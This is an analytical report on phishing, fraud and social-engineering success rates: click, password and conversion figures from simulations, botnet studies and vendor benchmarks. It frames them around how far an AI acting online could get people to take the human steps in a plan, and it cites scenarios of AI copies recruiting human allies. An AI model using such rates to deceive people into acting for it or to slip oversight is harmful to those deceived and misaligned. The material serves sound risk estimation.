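# How often people online can be brought to cooperate with a plan: success rates of phishing, fraud and social engineering, and what AI changes

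## Why a digital plan can depend on other people

Social engineering means getting people to give access, information or money by deceiving them. The most familiar form is phishing, in which the same deceptive message is sent to many people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and vishing uses a telephone or other voice call. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about such crimes through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists just over a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Internet-enabled fraud made up 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses.

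Those totals leave out nearly everyone who ignored the message, hung up or asked a colleague about it. To judge how well such schemes work, we need to count those people too. A plan carried out over the internet may at some point need a person to click a link, hand over a password, send money or approve a request. How likely that person is to do it matters for estimating fraud risk. It also bears on an argument about how much an AI system could get done in the world with only an internet connection.

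Several different numbers go by the name "success rate", and they can differ a great deal for the same campaign:

- The click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link in a message. The denominator may be messages sent, delivered or opened, so it needs stating every time.
- The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who end by giving what the sender wanted, such as a payment or a working password.
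- The compliance rate covers only people already in a conversation, and is the share of them who do what the other party asks.
- The reporting rate is the share of people contacted who alert someone able to act on it.

Uplift is the change in a success rate when AI replaces or assists a human. A rise from 10% to 15% is an uplift of 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

### Friction

In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that pile up and make a simple plan hard to complete. His example, in book 1, chapter 7, is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, a distance of four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and darkness, and he is glad to arrive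 anywhere at all. Each obstacle is minor and easy to understand, but Clausewitz writes that in war such difficulties accumulate until "the simplest thing is difficult".

He traces much of the friction to people. An army consists of individuals, though it looks like one machine, and each of them can be a source of friction. Even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay.

Friction is a different problem from ignorance. In the next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz lists danger, bodily effort, information and friction as separate elements before grouping all four under a general friction. The narrow sense is more useful here. A planner who does not know which form a company uses, or who signs it, lacks information, and research will fix that. But she may know all of it and still fail because the person who signs is on holiday, hesitates, or asks a colleague whether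 the form looks right. The two problems overlap a little, since someone who knows the holiday calendar can pick a better week, but the distinction matters for AI because greater intelligence mainly helps with not knowing things.

The analogy fits badly in one respect, because Clausewitz's soldiers more or less want the order to succeed, while a clerk who realizes a request is fraudulent does not. An online plan can therefore meet active resistance as well as ordinary delay, and delay gives people time to become suspicious.

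### Does an AI escape it?

The argument that an AI acting online would escape most friction starts from the fact that software is fast, easy to copy, and can be run again after a failure. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines millions of instances of a very capable model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and with every interface that a remote worker has. He doubts that the lack of a body would matter much, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

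Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The blog post *The real AI deploys itself* applies the idea to businesses and governments adopting AI. It argues that expert labour can already overcome distrust, bureaucracy and the difficulty of fitting a new tool into old workflows, but that such labour is scarce and sufficiently capable AI would end the scarcity.

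This is persuasive for steps that involve only software. A thousand failed attempts at a programming problem use up only some computing time. A group of identical AI copies has no least reliable member, although the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

But many online plans contain human steps, where a person must act before the plan can go on. Even the scenarios above contain them. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit his fast-thinking model. Karnofsky's AIs recruit "human allies" to rent servers and acquire property, any of whom could refuse, delay or call the police. *The real AI deploys itself* concedes that friction might persist, though "not by default", and that people can use their labour to add friction as well as to remove it.

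Speed stops helping when a plan has to wait for a person. A request written in one second waits just as long for a clerk to return from lunch as one that took an hour to write. Copying the request still helps when any target will do, because the sender can approach thousands of people and needs only a small share of them to comply. It helps much less when the plan needs one particular company, which may have only one relevant clerk, because she will remember the first attempt when the second arrives.

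So the disagreement is about how many steps in a given plan depend on other people, and how often an AI could get people to take those steps. The claim that AI persuasion will become overwhelming concerns only the second question, and it needs its own evidence.

### What the person has to do

Human steps differ in how much they ask of someone, and a rate measured on one kind transfers poorly to another.

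Clicking a link takes the least effort. It is done in a second, and people may hardly notice that they made a decision. Disclosing information takes a little more, because the person has to hand over something specific, such as a password or a document. Paying has a visible cost, which gives people a reason to stop and think, though many pay anyway. The FBI describes a 2025 case in which home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys.

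Approving is unusual because the approver often gives up nothing of their own. An approver's job is to look for reasons to say no, which should make approval hard to get. But the request usually comes from a colleague, who seems to have vouched for it.

The most demanding kind of cooperation is work that lasts for weeks, because someone who rents property, runs errands or answers messages for another person could quit or question the job's purpose on any day. This kind includes hired help, which need not involve deception, and much of the labour inside fraud itself. At least until recently, large-scale scams needed many workers. According to the FBI, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of fraud in 2025.

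### One example: a supplier's new bank account

Most real plans combine several of these steps. For example, when a company receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, a clerk must enter the new account and a manager must approve it. Suppliers do change banks, so the request may be honest or fraudulent, and the same people handle it either way.

Ordinary accounting software can enforce the division of labour. Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* describes a process in which one user enters a vendor's new bank details, which take effect only when an approver accepts them. The approver can reject the change or delegate the decision to someone else. A company has to switch the feature on and choose which fields it protects.

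Many organisations add an independent check by confirming a request through a second channel that the requester does not control. In its *Banking Verification Form* (2026), the Wyoming State Auditor's Office tells state agencies never to process a bank change based on email alone. An employee must call the supplier back or confirm the change face to face, and the call-back number must not come from the person requesting the change. UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, accepts confirmation through contact details already on record or on an invoice it paid before the request. It does not accept a call to the number on the new invoice or a reply to the email that asked for the change.

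With those controls in place, the plan looks like this:

| Stage | Who must act | Human step | Why it may stall or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Clerk | Opens it and takes it up | Clerk is away, or ignores it |
| Independent check | Clerk, then someone at the real supplier | Confirms the change | Nobody answers, or the supplier knows nothing about it |
| Entry | Clerk | Enters the new account | Paperwork is missing, or a colleague raises a doubt |
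| Approval | Manager | Approves | Manager rejects it, delegates it or leaves it waiting |
| Payment | Accounts staff | Pay the next invoice | No invoice is due yet |

An honest supplier also faces nearly every delay in the table. The two cases differ at the check, because the real supplier will confirm a real change and deny a false one.

People outside the plan can also expose it afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, investigated a group of such frauds in 2018. The law firm Covington notes in *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018) that some came to light only when the real suppliers asked about unpaid bills.

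The same investigation illustrates how a fraud can get past several employees. Journal of Accountancy's *SEC issues cyberfraud alert* recounts that fraudsters first tricked purchasing staff into giving them access to real purchase orders and invoices, then asked for a change of bank details. The purchasing staff forwarded the request to the accounting staff who kept the supplier records, and the companies paid outstanding invoices into the fraudsters' foreign accounts. The fraud involved at least three human steps, but they were not independent checks, because the accounting staff received the new details from their own colleagues. In another case, according to Covington, an accounting employee ignored the company's rule that two people must authorise a wire payment, so the rule gave no protection.

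An attacker can also sometimes remove a human step altogether. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, alleges that a scammer targeting the City of Portland posed as an employee of a city contractor, gained access to a payment system and changed the contractor's bank account there. If the system accepted the change directly, no clerk had to enter it. This is the best argument for the view that software skill removes friction, because an attacker who gets into the right system can skip the people who would have acted as a check.

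That plan still failed, for a reason its author did not control. The FBI had dealt with the receiving account a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million to it. The account's owner was also a victim, of an overpayment scam, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Because of a freeze at that time, the receiving bank asked the bank in Oregon whether the city's wire was genuine. The scheme had relied on a go-between, and one victim's report exposed the next theft. Federal agents seized more than $6.7 million.

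### Why crime is the best comparison available, and where it misleads

Nobody has run large trials of whether clerks and managers will cooperate with an AI's plans in general. The closest evidence comes from fraud and security testing. Victims of online crime file almost 3,000 complaints a day with the FBI. Business email compromise, the category that covers most fraudulent changes of supplier accounts, accounted for 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. These figures don't show what share of attempts succeed, because a clerk who called the supplier and deleted the email rarely appears in them. In security tests, organisations send harmless phishing messages to their own staff or hire a red team, a group that attacks the organisation with its permission to test its defences. The testers know how many people they approached, so they can calculate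 a success rate.

A more basic reason for the comparison is that much of the friction comes from the recipient's side, whoever sends the request. The recipient may be away, may need someone's approval, or may call a known number to check the request.

Success rates from crime and security tests could badly understate how much cooperation an AI with a budget can obtain, because they mostly measure deception, and plain payment might be enough. The target of a fraud may see through it, but a contractor who gets the market rate for an ordinary-looking job may have nothing to see through. This probably matters most for errands and long jobs. It matters less for a manager's approval, since offering money for that is a bribe, which the manager could report.

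The other problem is that the attackers in these data appear to be mostly human. Complainants mentioned AI in 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, about 2%. They mentioned it in 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, roughly 0.5%. The FBI warns that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, so AI may have contributed to more of the recorded fraud than these shares show.

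The figures can reasonably serve as a baseline for human attackers, with the uplift from AI estimated separately for each step that depends on a person. The uplift will probably be larger where the person decides from the message alone, as with a click, and smaller where the outcome depends on a call to the real supplier.

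## Reading a phishing click rate

Organisations probably measure link clicks more often than any other step that relies on a person, yet published click rates range from under 2% to over 50%. Some of that variation comes from differences between workforces, and much of the rest comes from what the testers sent, whom they counted, and what they treated as falling for the message. A click rate is of little use in an estimate unless the reader knows those conditions.

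### One workforce, ten messages

The most informative source is a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing there between January and October 2023 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The security team randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one of ten different messages each month. Four groups saw some kind of training page when they clicked, while the control group saw only an error page. The cleaned data covered 19,789 active, full-time employees.

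Click rates varied widely with the message. Two warnings about an account or password drew clicks from about 1.8% of recipients. Five messages, including shared documents and a notice about enrolling for benefits, drew between 7.6% and 10.3%. A message about a traffic ticket drew 18.6%, one about a change to the dress code 27.7%, and one about a change to the vacation policy 30.8%. The theme of a message predicted little about its click rate. The enrolment and vacation messages both concerned benefits, but the vacation message drew four times as many clicks.

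The average click rate across all of the roughly 148,000 messages was 12.7%. That average depends mostly on which templates the security team picked, and another selection from the same library could have made it much higher or lower. The messages were stock templates, so even the 30.8% click rate didn't depend on research into individual recipients.

The click rate also depends on the period it covers. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month 56% of the same employees had clicked at least once. A report could fairly call either figure "the share of staff who fell for phishing". The lower one estimates how likely a given person is to act on a given message. The higher one is relevant when the sender doesn't care which employee clicks and can keep trying for months.

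In the trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once, about 26% at least twice, and 3.5% at least four times. If everyone had run the same 12.7% risk with each message, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once, so clicks were only somewhat concentrated in repeat clickers. Hundreds of employees avoided seven messages and clicked on the eighth. These results give little support to the idea that a small careless minority does nearly all the clicking.

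### Who is in the denominator

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides both clicks and reports by the number of people sent the message. Other denominators give different rates. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 messages and 900 arrive. If 450 recipients open the message and 45 click, the click rate is 4.5% of messages sent, 5% of messages delivered and 10% of messages opened.

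The number of messages sent is the right denominator for estimating a plan's success from its beginning, because it includes people who never looked at the message. The number opened is a poor denominator because testers usually detect an opening through a tiny image that the email program loads, and some programs block such images or load them automatically.

Testers also decide which accounts and clicks to count. Ho and colleagues excluded accounts whose owners never logged in during the study. This makes sense for measuring how people behave, but it produces a higher click rate than an outsider with an old address list would see. The researchers also excluded visits that Microsoft's software had made to links automatically. A benchmark that includes such visits overstates how many people clicked.

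The spam filter probably matters more than any of this. An organisation running a simulation normally sets its email system to let the test messages through. UC San Diego Health got this setting wrong for one control group cohort in each of two months, and the system quarantined nearly all of the messages to those employees. The researchers excluded the affected cohorts.

The trial's click rates therefore cover only messages that reached the inbox. A real sender has no arrangement to ensure delivery. If a filter stopped nine messages in ten, a click rate of 10% among delivered messages would become 1% of messages sent. The 90% blocking rate is only an illustration. The two failed months don't give a better estimate, because results for stock templates sent by a known testing company are weak evidence of how often filters catch a new attack.

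### Scoring how hard a message is

Because messages differ so much, comparing two click rates requires a measure of how hard each message is for people to recognise as phishing. The NIST Phish Scale, the main public attempt at such a measure, rates this difficulty using two scores.

The first is the number of cues, which are visible features that could give the message away. The guide lists 23 kinds, such as spelling errors, mismatched links, generic greetings and threats. Raters count every instance, so three spelling errors count as three cues. The guide rates 1 to 8 cues as "few", 9 to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many".

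The second score is premise alignment, or how well the message's story fits the people who receive it. Raters give each of five elements an even number from 0 to 8:

- how closely the message mimics a workplace process
- its relevance to the recipients' work
- its fit with current events inside or outside the organisation
- how much worry it creates about not clicking
- how much training or warning the recipients have had about such messages

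They add the first four and subtract the fifth, which gives a rating between −8 and 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The two categories then determine the difficulty:

| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
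| Many (15+) | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

For example, a message with ten cues and element scores of 6, 6, 2 and 4, sent to staff with moderate training (4), has an alignment rating of 14 and is moderately difficult to detect. The same message could get a different rating at another company, since four of the five elements clearly depend on the recipients and their workplace.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) applied the scale at a US financial technology firm, where 12,511 employees each received one simulated message. The click rate was 7.0% for messages labelled easy, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. They present this as the first large-scale validation of the scale.

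The difference in clicks is real, but the paper's "easy" and "hard" labels are difficult to reconcile with the NIST scale. Two attachment messages have the same scores in the paper, 14 cues and moderate alignment, but one is labelled easy and the other hard. Two messages with at most 14 cues and high alignment are also labelled easy, though they would be very difficult under the NIST table. None of the messages labelled hard would be very difficult, and two would fall in the table's least difficult cell.

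The study found that click rates at this firm roughly doubled between one set of messages and another. It doesn't show that someone could score a new message with the guide and predict its click rate. Even if we accept the difficulty labels, difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, though such figures are always low when few people click. Rozema and Davis also question how long the scale will remain useful, because AI-written messages may lack the errors it counts.

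### Training and warnings

Most employees in these studies knew that their employer ran phishing tests. UC San Diego Health told staff about the tests but not their dates, and the financial firm tells employees when they join. Neither study compares warned employees with unwarned ones, so we don't know how much, if at all, knowing about the tests changed the click rate. A specific alert about a message already going round would presumably reduce clicks much more than knowing that tests happen.

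Training is better studied, and its effect is small. At UC San Diego Health, the trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant relative reduction of about 9.5%. Click rates varied far more by message, with a gap of 29 points between the weakest and the strongest. On the vacation message, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups.

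Part of the explanation is that few people did the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were given one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues leave the question open but lean slightly towards the first explanation, because people who finished a static training page showed no such advantage, and carefulness alone should have helped them too. They also found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click.

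At the financial firm, Rozema and Davis compared a lecture course, the same course with interactive exercises, and no training. About 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.450). The control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone to complete annual training for compliance reasons, so the margin of error on the difference is close to 3 percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a benefit of 1.7 points. It therefore doesn't contradict the San Diego trial, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

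Training seemed to reduce clicks on the hard messages by 9 to 10 points relative to the easy ones. Rozema and Davis say that the overall interaction between training and difficulty was not significant, but they report p = 0.014, which would pass the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also relies on the control employees who happened to get a hard message, probably fewer than 200 people. The effect might be real, which would matter because the hard messages are the ones to worry about, but the evidence is too weak to use in an estimate.

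A 15-month ETH Zurich study of about 14,000 employees also found no benefit from this kind of training. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still calls the value of phishing simulation training "hotly-debated".

These results also raise a problem for the Phish Scale, which can take 8 points off a message's alignment rating for extensive training, enough to move it from strong to weak. If training changes click rates by only a percentage point or two, that deduction is much too large, and messages sent to well-trained staff will be rated easier to spot than they are.

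### From the click to the password

A click can be enough for an attacker when the linked page delivers malicious software. Many plans also need the person to enter a password, and fewer people do. The San Diego trial stopped at the click, so its results don't show how many employees would have entered one.

According to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), the security company Fortra examined more than 7,500 campaigns with 14 million recipients. Of those recipients, 5.42% clicked, 1.99% submitted a password, and 10.5% reported the message. That is about 37 passwords for every 100 clicks.

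That ratio may not hold for other messages. For the vacation message at UC San Diego Health, it would predict that about 11% of recipients would hand over a password, but people who click out of curiosity about their holidays may well stop when a login page appears. The ratio can also change over time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports data from Pistachio, a company that sells automated phishing tests. Between the six-month and twelve-month stages of its programmes, clicks fell by 27% and password submissions fell by 41%. A password rate measured directly is therefore more reliable than one estimated from clicks.

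### What the vendors' benchmarks can support

Companies that sell phishing tests have far more data than any academic study. KnowBe4, one of the largest, bases its 2026 figures on 42 million simulations with 14.8 million users. KnowBe4 (2026) reports that 33.2% of employees are "likely to engage with a phishing attack" before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year.

KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), in the company's online summary, counts people who "click, open, or otherwise engage" with a test, but it is not entirely clear what "engage" covers. The previous edition, KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), treats the same measure as a click rate and says one in three employees clicked the link. If opening a message counts, the baseline could be far above the true click rate.

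The baseline is also much higher than at UC San Diego Health. KnowBe4 reports 54% for large healthcare organisations, whereas the San Diego employees started at 9.7% and reached 56% only after eight messages. Some of the gap may reflect prior training, because the medical centre already required an annual course, which used KnowBe4's material. The gap could also arise if KnowBe4's first message was more tempting, or if organisations tend to buy training after discovering that their staff are easy to fool.

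The fall to 4.2% is harder to accept as an effect of training. KnowBe4 tests an organisation before its training starts, again within 90 days, and again after a year or more, with no control group. At the San Diego click rates, a company that sent the vacation message first and the password warning a year later would see its click rate drop by 94% without training anyone. Employees may also learn to recognise the tests. And the one-year results come only from organisations that kept the programme going that long, which probably take security more seriously than those that stopped.

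A high first figure and a low last one both help KnowBe4 sell training. That doesn't make the counts false, but it affects which comparisons the company publishes and how carefully anyone checks them. In its press release, KnowBe4 reports that susceptibility falls by 79% after a year, but in a blog post from the same day it reports 87%. The fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is 87%, while 79% matches the fall from the 90-day figure.

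Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* covers smaller companies. Its findings are based on 123,692 users at the 648 organisations that had a complete 12-month record. The paper also mentions a larger total of 2,473,158 simulations at 1,288 organisations. In their first test, 1.57% of the 123,692 users gave away their credentials. Over the full year, the share who clicked at least once ranged from 26% to 41% across departments. It was 28.5% among IT staff, so technical knowledge offered limited protection.

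Pistachio's data have a selection problem similar to KnowBe4's, because about half of Pistachio's organisations dropped out of the analysis. Its commercial interest is slightly different, since it sells tests that adapt their difficulty to each user. Pistachio correctly argues in its report that a falling click rate means little unless the tests stay hard, but this argument also favours its product.

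Pistachio's claim of a "shift towards vigilance" needs care because it rests on the ratio of reports to clicks, which can rise even when reports fall. Users reported messages 1.8 times as often as they clicked them at the twelve-month stage, up from 1.3 times at three months. But reports fell by 19% between the six-month and twelve-month stages, and the ratio kept rising only because clicks fell faster. As Pogorelec points out, the stages also cover overlapping groups rather than the same people, and users at six months received more tests each (3.5 on average, against 2.8 at twelve months). The 1.57% figure avoids these problems because it comes from one test at the start. It is close to Fortra's 1.99%, which comes from a much larger set of campaigns. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both companies' averages depend on the mix of messages they sent.

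### Ranges to use

The ranges below apply to email that has passed the spam filter and was sent to employees who know their employer runs phishing tests. For a real outside sender, the click rate per message sent is the single-message rate times the chance of getting through the filter, which none of these sources measures. KnowBe4's baseline of a third has no row of its own because its definition is uncertain, but it is not far above the highest single-message rate at UC San Diego Health.

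| Outcome | Reasonable range | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on one unconvincing message | About 2% | Two account warnings at one medical centre | Ho and colleagues |
| Click on one ordinary workplace message | 7–15% | Generic templates, not tailored to individuals | Ho and colleagues; Rozema and Davis |
| Click on one unusually effective message | 18–31% | The top three of ten messages, at one medical centre | Ho and colleagues |
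| At least one click over many months | 26–56% | Repeated, varied messages; the top figure is for eight months at a medical centre, the rest for a year at smaller firms | Ho and colleagues; Pistachio |
| Password entered after one message | 1.5–2% | Vendor averages over messages of mixed difficulty | Campus Technology; Pistachio |
| Reduction in clicks from ordinary training | 0–2 points | Average over all messages; any larger effect on hard messages is uncertain | Ho and colleagues; Rozema and Davis |

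## From a click to a payment: conversion rates in real fraud

Workplace phishing tests measure only whether people click or give up a password. A real fraudster first has to get past the spam filter, and after the click still needs the victim to pay or the stolen password to work. Measuring how many attempts fail at these steps requires watching a real campaign from the inside, which few researchers have managed to do.

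### Inside the Storm botnet

The most complete count is still *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), which followed about 470 million spam emails in the spring of 2008. The emails came from Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely.

In Storm, a few master servers issued instructions, "proxy" machines passed them on, and "worker" machines sent the email. The researchers ran eight proxies of their own and altered the instructions that passed through them. The workers sent the same kinds of spam to the same people as before, but the links now led to websites the researchers controlled.

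One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm advertised, up to the point where a customer would enter personal and payment details. When a visitor clicked the checkout button, the site showed an error page and the researchers counted a sale. The other site posed as an electronic greeting-card service, a trick Storm used to get people to install its malware. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it. They sent no extra spam, and the people who clicked were safer than they would have been otherwise.

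| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard malware | April Fool malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Reached an inbox | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages sent per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |
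| Visits per success | 376 | 12 | 12 |

About three in four messages failed before any mail server accepted them. Only 1 in 7,900 of the accepted pharmacy messages led to a visit. Most of those messages probably never reached an inbox, so the visit rate is a poor measure of how often people click on spam they see. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let through about 1 pharmacy message in 15,000 and Hotmail let through none. A commercial filter on fairly permissive settings let through 1 in 760.

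If that last filter had been typical, about 455,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and 2.3% of them would have led to a visit, which is close to the click rate for the least convincing workplace tests. The real rate was probably lower, because many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filter, so more messages would have reached inboxes. Still, filters could easily account for more of the loss than human caution does, and a sender who got past them would be much more likely to succeed.

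People were far more willing to run a free program than to buy something. About one in 12 visits to the greeting-card site ended with someone running the program, while one in 376 visits to the pharmacy site reached the checkout. This fits the idea that a visible cost makes people stop and think, although different people visited the two sites.

The pharmacy customers weren't necessarily deceived, either. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues later made more than 100 purchases from shops advertised by spam, and they describe one order that arrived after ten days. The malware campaigns are therefore the better guide to fraud.

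These rates are imprecise. With only 28 sales, chance alone leaves the sales rate uncertain, between roughly one in 9 million and one in 19 million. Some of the 28 buyers might not have paid, since the site never asked for a card number. Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against using their rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns, and that advice seems right, especially after 18 years of changes in filtering. The study is more useful for showing at which stages messages and potential buyers are lost.

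### How one sale in 12.5 million could pay

CCIED's web summary of the project, *Spamalytics*, rounds the pharmacy result to one sale per 12.5 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. The spammers probably earned a commission from a separate pharmacy business. Kanich and colleagues assume the commission was about half the revenue, which would leave the spammers roughly $4 per million messages.

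Hiring someone to send the spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million. The campaign makes sense only if the people behind it owned the botnet and could send another million messages for almost nothing. The researchers found some evidence that they did own it. The pharmacy campaign targeted almost the same mix of email domains as the malware campaigns, which the botnet's owners must have run themselves.

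The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaled up, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. The malware campaigns could have added 3,500 to 8,500 infected computers a day to the network that sent the spam. The researchers guess that the main cost was the pay of two or three good programmers. These are big extrapolations from 28 abandoned shopping carts, but they show how the business could work.

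So a tiny success rate can be enough when attempts cost almost nothing and any target will do. But sellers who advertised through mass spam also needed banks to handle their payments, and they couldn't easily replace a bank that refused. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software they studied.

### From a visit to a stolen account

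A much larger share of visitors respond to a phishing page than to a pharmacy site advertised by spam. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) examined the logs of 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms. Submitted forms averaged 13.7% of page views, ranging from 3% to 45% across the pages. The least successful pages the researchers inspected were crude, with only boxes for a username and password. Better design may explain much of the difference, but they didn't test that.

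Headlines soon misreported the 45% figure as the success rate of phishing emails, as examples collected in *Phishing Success Rates and Google Phish* (Warner, 2014) show. The figure is the share of visitors who submitted a form on the most successful of 100 pages, so it leaves out everyone who never received the email or ignored it. If 10% of recipients clicked, the average page would collect a form from 1.4% of recipients and the best page from 4.5%. The 1.4% figure is close to the password rates that vendors report from workplace tests, though in those tests fewer people click and a larger share of those who do enter a password.

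Bursztein and colleagues warn that phishing pages on Google Forms may not be typical. More than 99% of the email addresses people entered came from .edu domains, possibly because universities had weaker spam filters. Submitted forms also don't always yield a working password. Hijackers had the right password for 75% of the accounts they tried, counting retries with small variations.

Turning a working password into money took human labour. To measure how quickly hijackers acted, the researchers entered 200 fake logins on phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20% of them within 30 minutes and 50% within seven hours. In real cases, hijackers spent three minutes on average deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, and abandoned those that weren't. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on a promising account. Five hijackers whose activity Google could observe worked office hours, took the same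 one-hour lunch break and did little work at weekends.

The most common scam the researchers observed was asking the owner's contacts for an emergency loan. It needed at least two rounds of email, which took a day or two at best. In a sample of 5,000 recovered accounts, half of the owners regained control within 13 hours. Many hijackers would therefore have lost access before anyone paid, and some prepared for this by moving the conversation to a lookalike account. Software could sort stolen accounts faster than these hijackers did, but it would still have to wait for the contacts to answer.

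### How many visitors lose money

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traced phishing victims as far as the fraudulent transaction. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the website they imitate, or send victims back there afterwards, so the real company's logs contain traces of the visits. The researchers worked with a major financial services company and analysed its data from October 2018 to September 2019.

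Of the visitors the company could match to a customer account, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The researchers also report 4.8 million victims who visited phishing pages, but that number counts web events. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people may have been closer to 2 million.

Oest and colleagues treat 7.42% as a minimum. Thieves could have used stolen details at other companies, where this study would have missed the fraud. The company also secured some accounts after the researchers flagged them, which presumably prevented some losses. But the study has no comparison group of customers who never visited a phishing page, some of whom must also have suffered fraud. The 7.42% also covers only people with an account at the company, and bulk phishing reaches many people without one. It is a reasonable estimate for customers who reach the page, but probably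 too high for visitors in general.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security services detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and by then more than 60% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings then took time to spread. Two hours after detection, attacks were less than half as effective as they had been just before it. The fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.2 days after the visit, so a company that knew which customers had visited could still protect many of them.

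The attacks behind these averages varied widely in size. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of known customers' visits, and the biggest lasted nearly nine months. Some operators replaced pages as they were blocked, so the average campaign lasted 13.6 days when the researchers grouped pages by web domain. A small number of skilled operators therefore do most of the damage. An estimate for a capable attacker should be based on that group, although the study doesn't report whether a larger share of their visitors lost money. It covers only one company and about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated that company.

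### When a low response rate is deliberate

All of these rates depend on what the attackers chose to send, and an attacker may have good reason not to maximise replies. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines why scam emails promising a share of a hidden fortune so often name a country famous for such scams, even though the scammers could easily lie about the country. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

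Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, while every reply begins a long and laborious correspondence. Someone who replies, talks for two weeks and then backs out has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd first email deters most of these people from replying.

He sets this out as a problem of choosing targets. Out of N people, a share d would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of them brings a net gain of G, and pursuing anyone else loses C. If the scammer pursues a fraction t of those who would pay and a fraction f of those who wouldn't, then:

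expected profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). When 1% of people would pay, the gain from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, which always means missing some people who would have paid.

As an invented example, suppose each reply costs a scammer $20 in time and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email that gets 1,000 replies and 10 payments brings in $20,000, which only covers the cost of handling the replies. An absurd email that gets 100 replies and 6 payments makes a profit of $10,000. The scammer should prefer the absurd email, even though it has a lower response rate and fewer victims.

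Now suppose that a conversation costs $1. The plausible email makes $19,000 and the absurd one $11,900, so the scammer should switch to the plausible one. The number of victims would rise from 6 to 10, even though people would be no more gullible. A low response rate in past fraud therefore doesn't show the most that an attacker could achieve. The rate may be low because the attacker's time is expensive, and AI could lower that cost. The effect should be larger for scams that need months of conversation, such as romance baiting.

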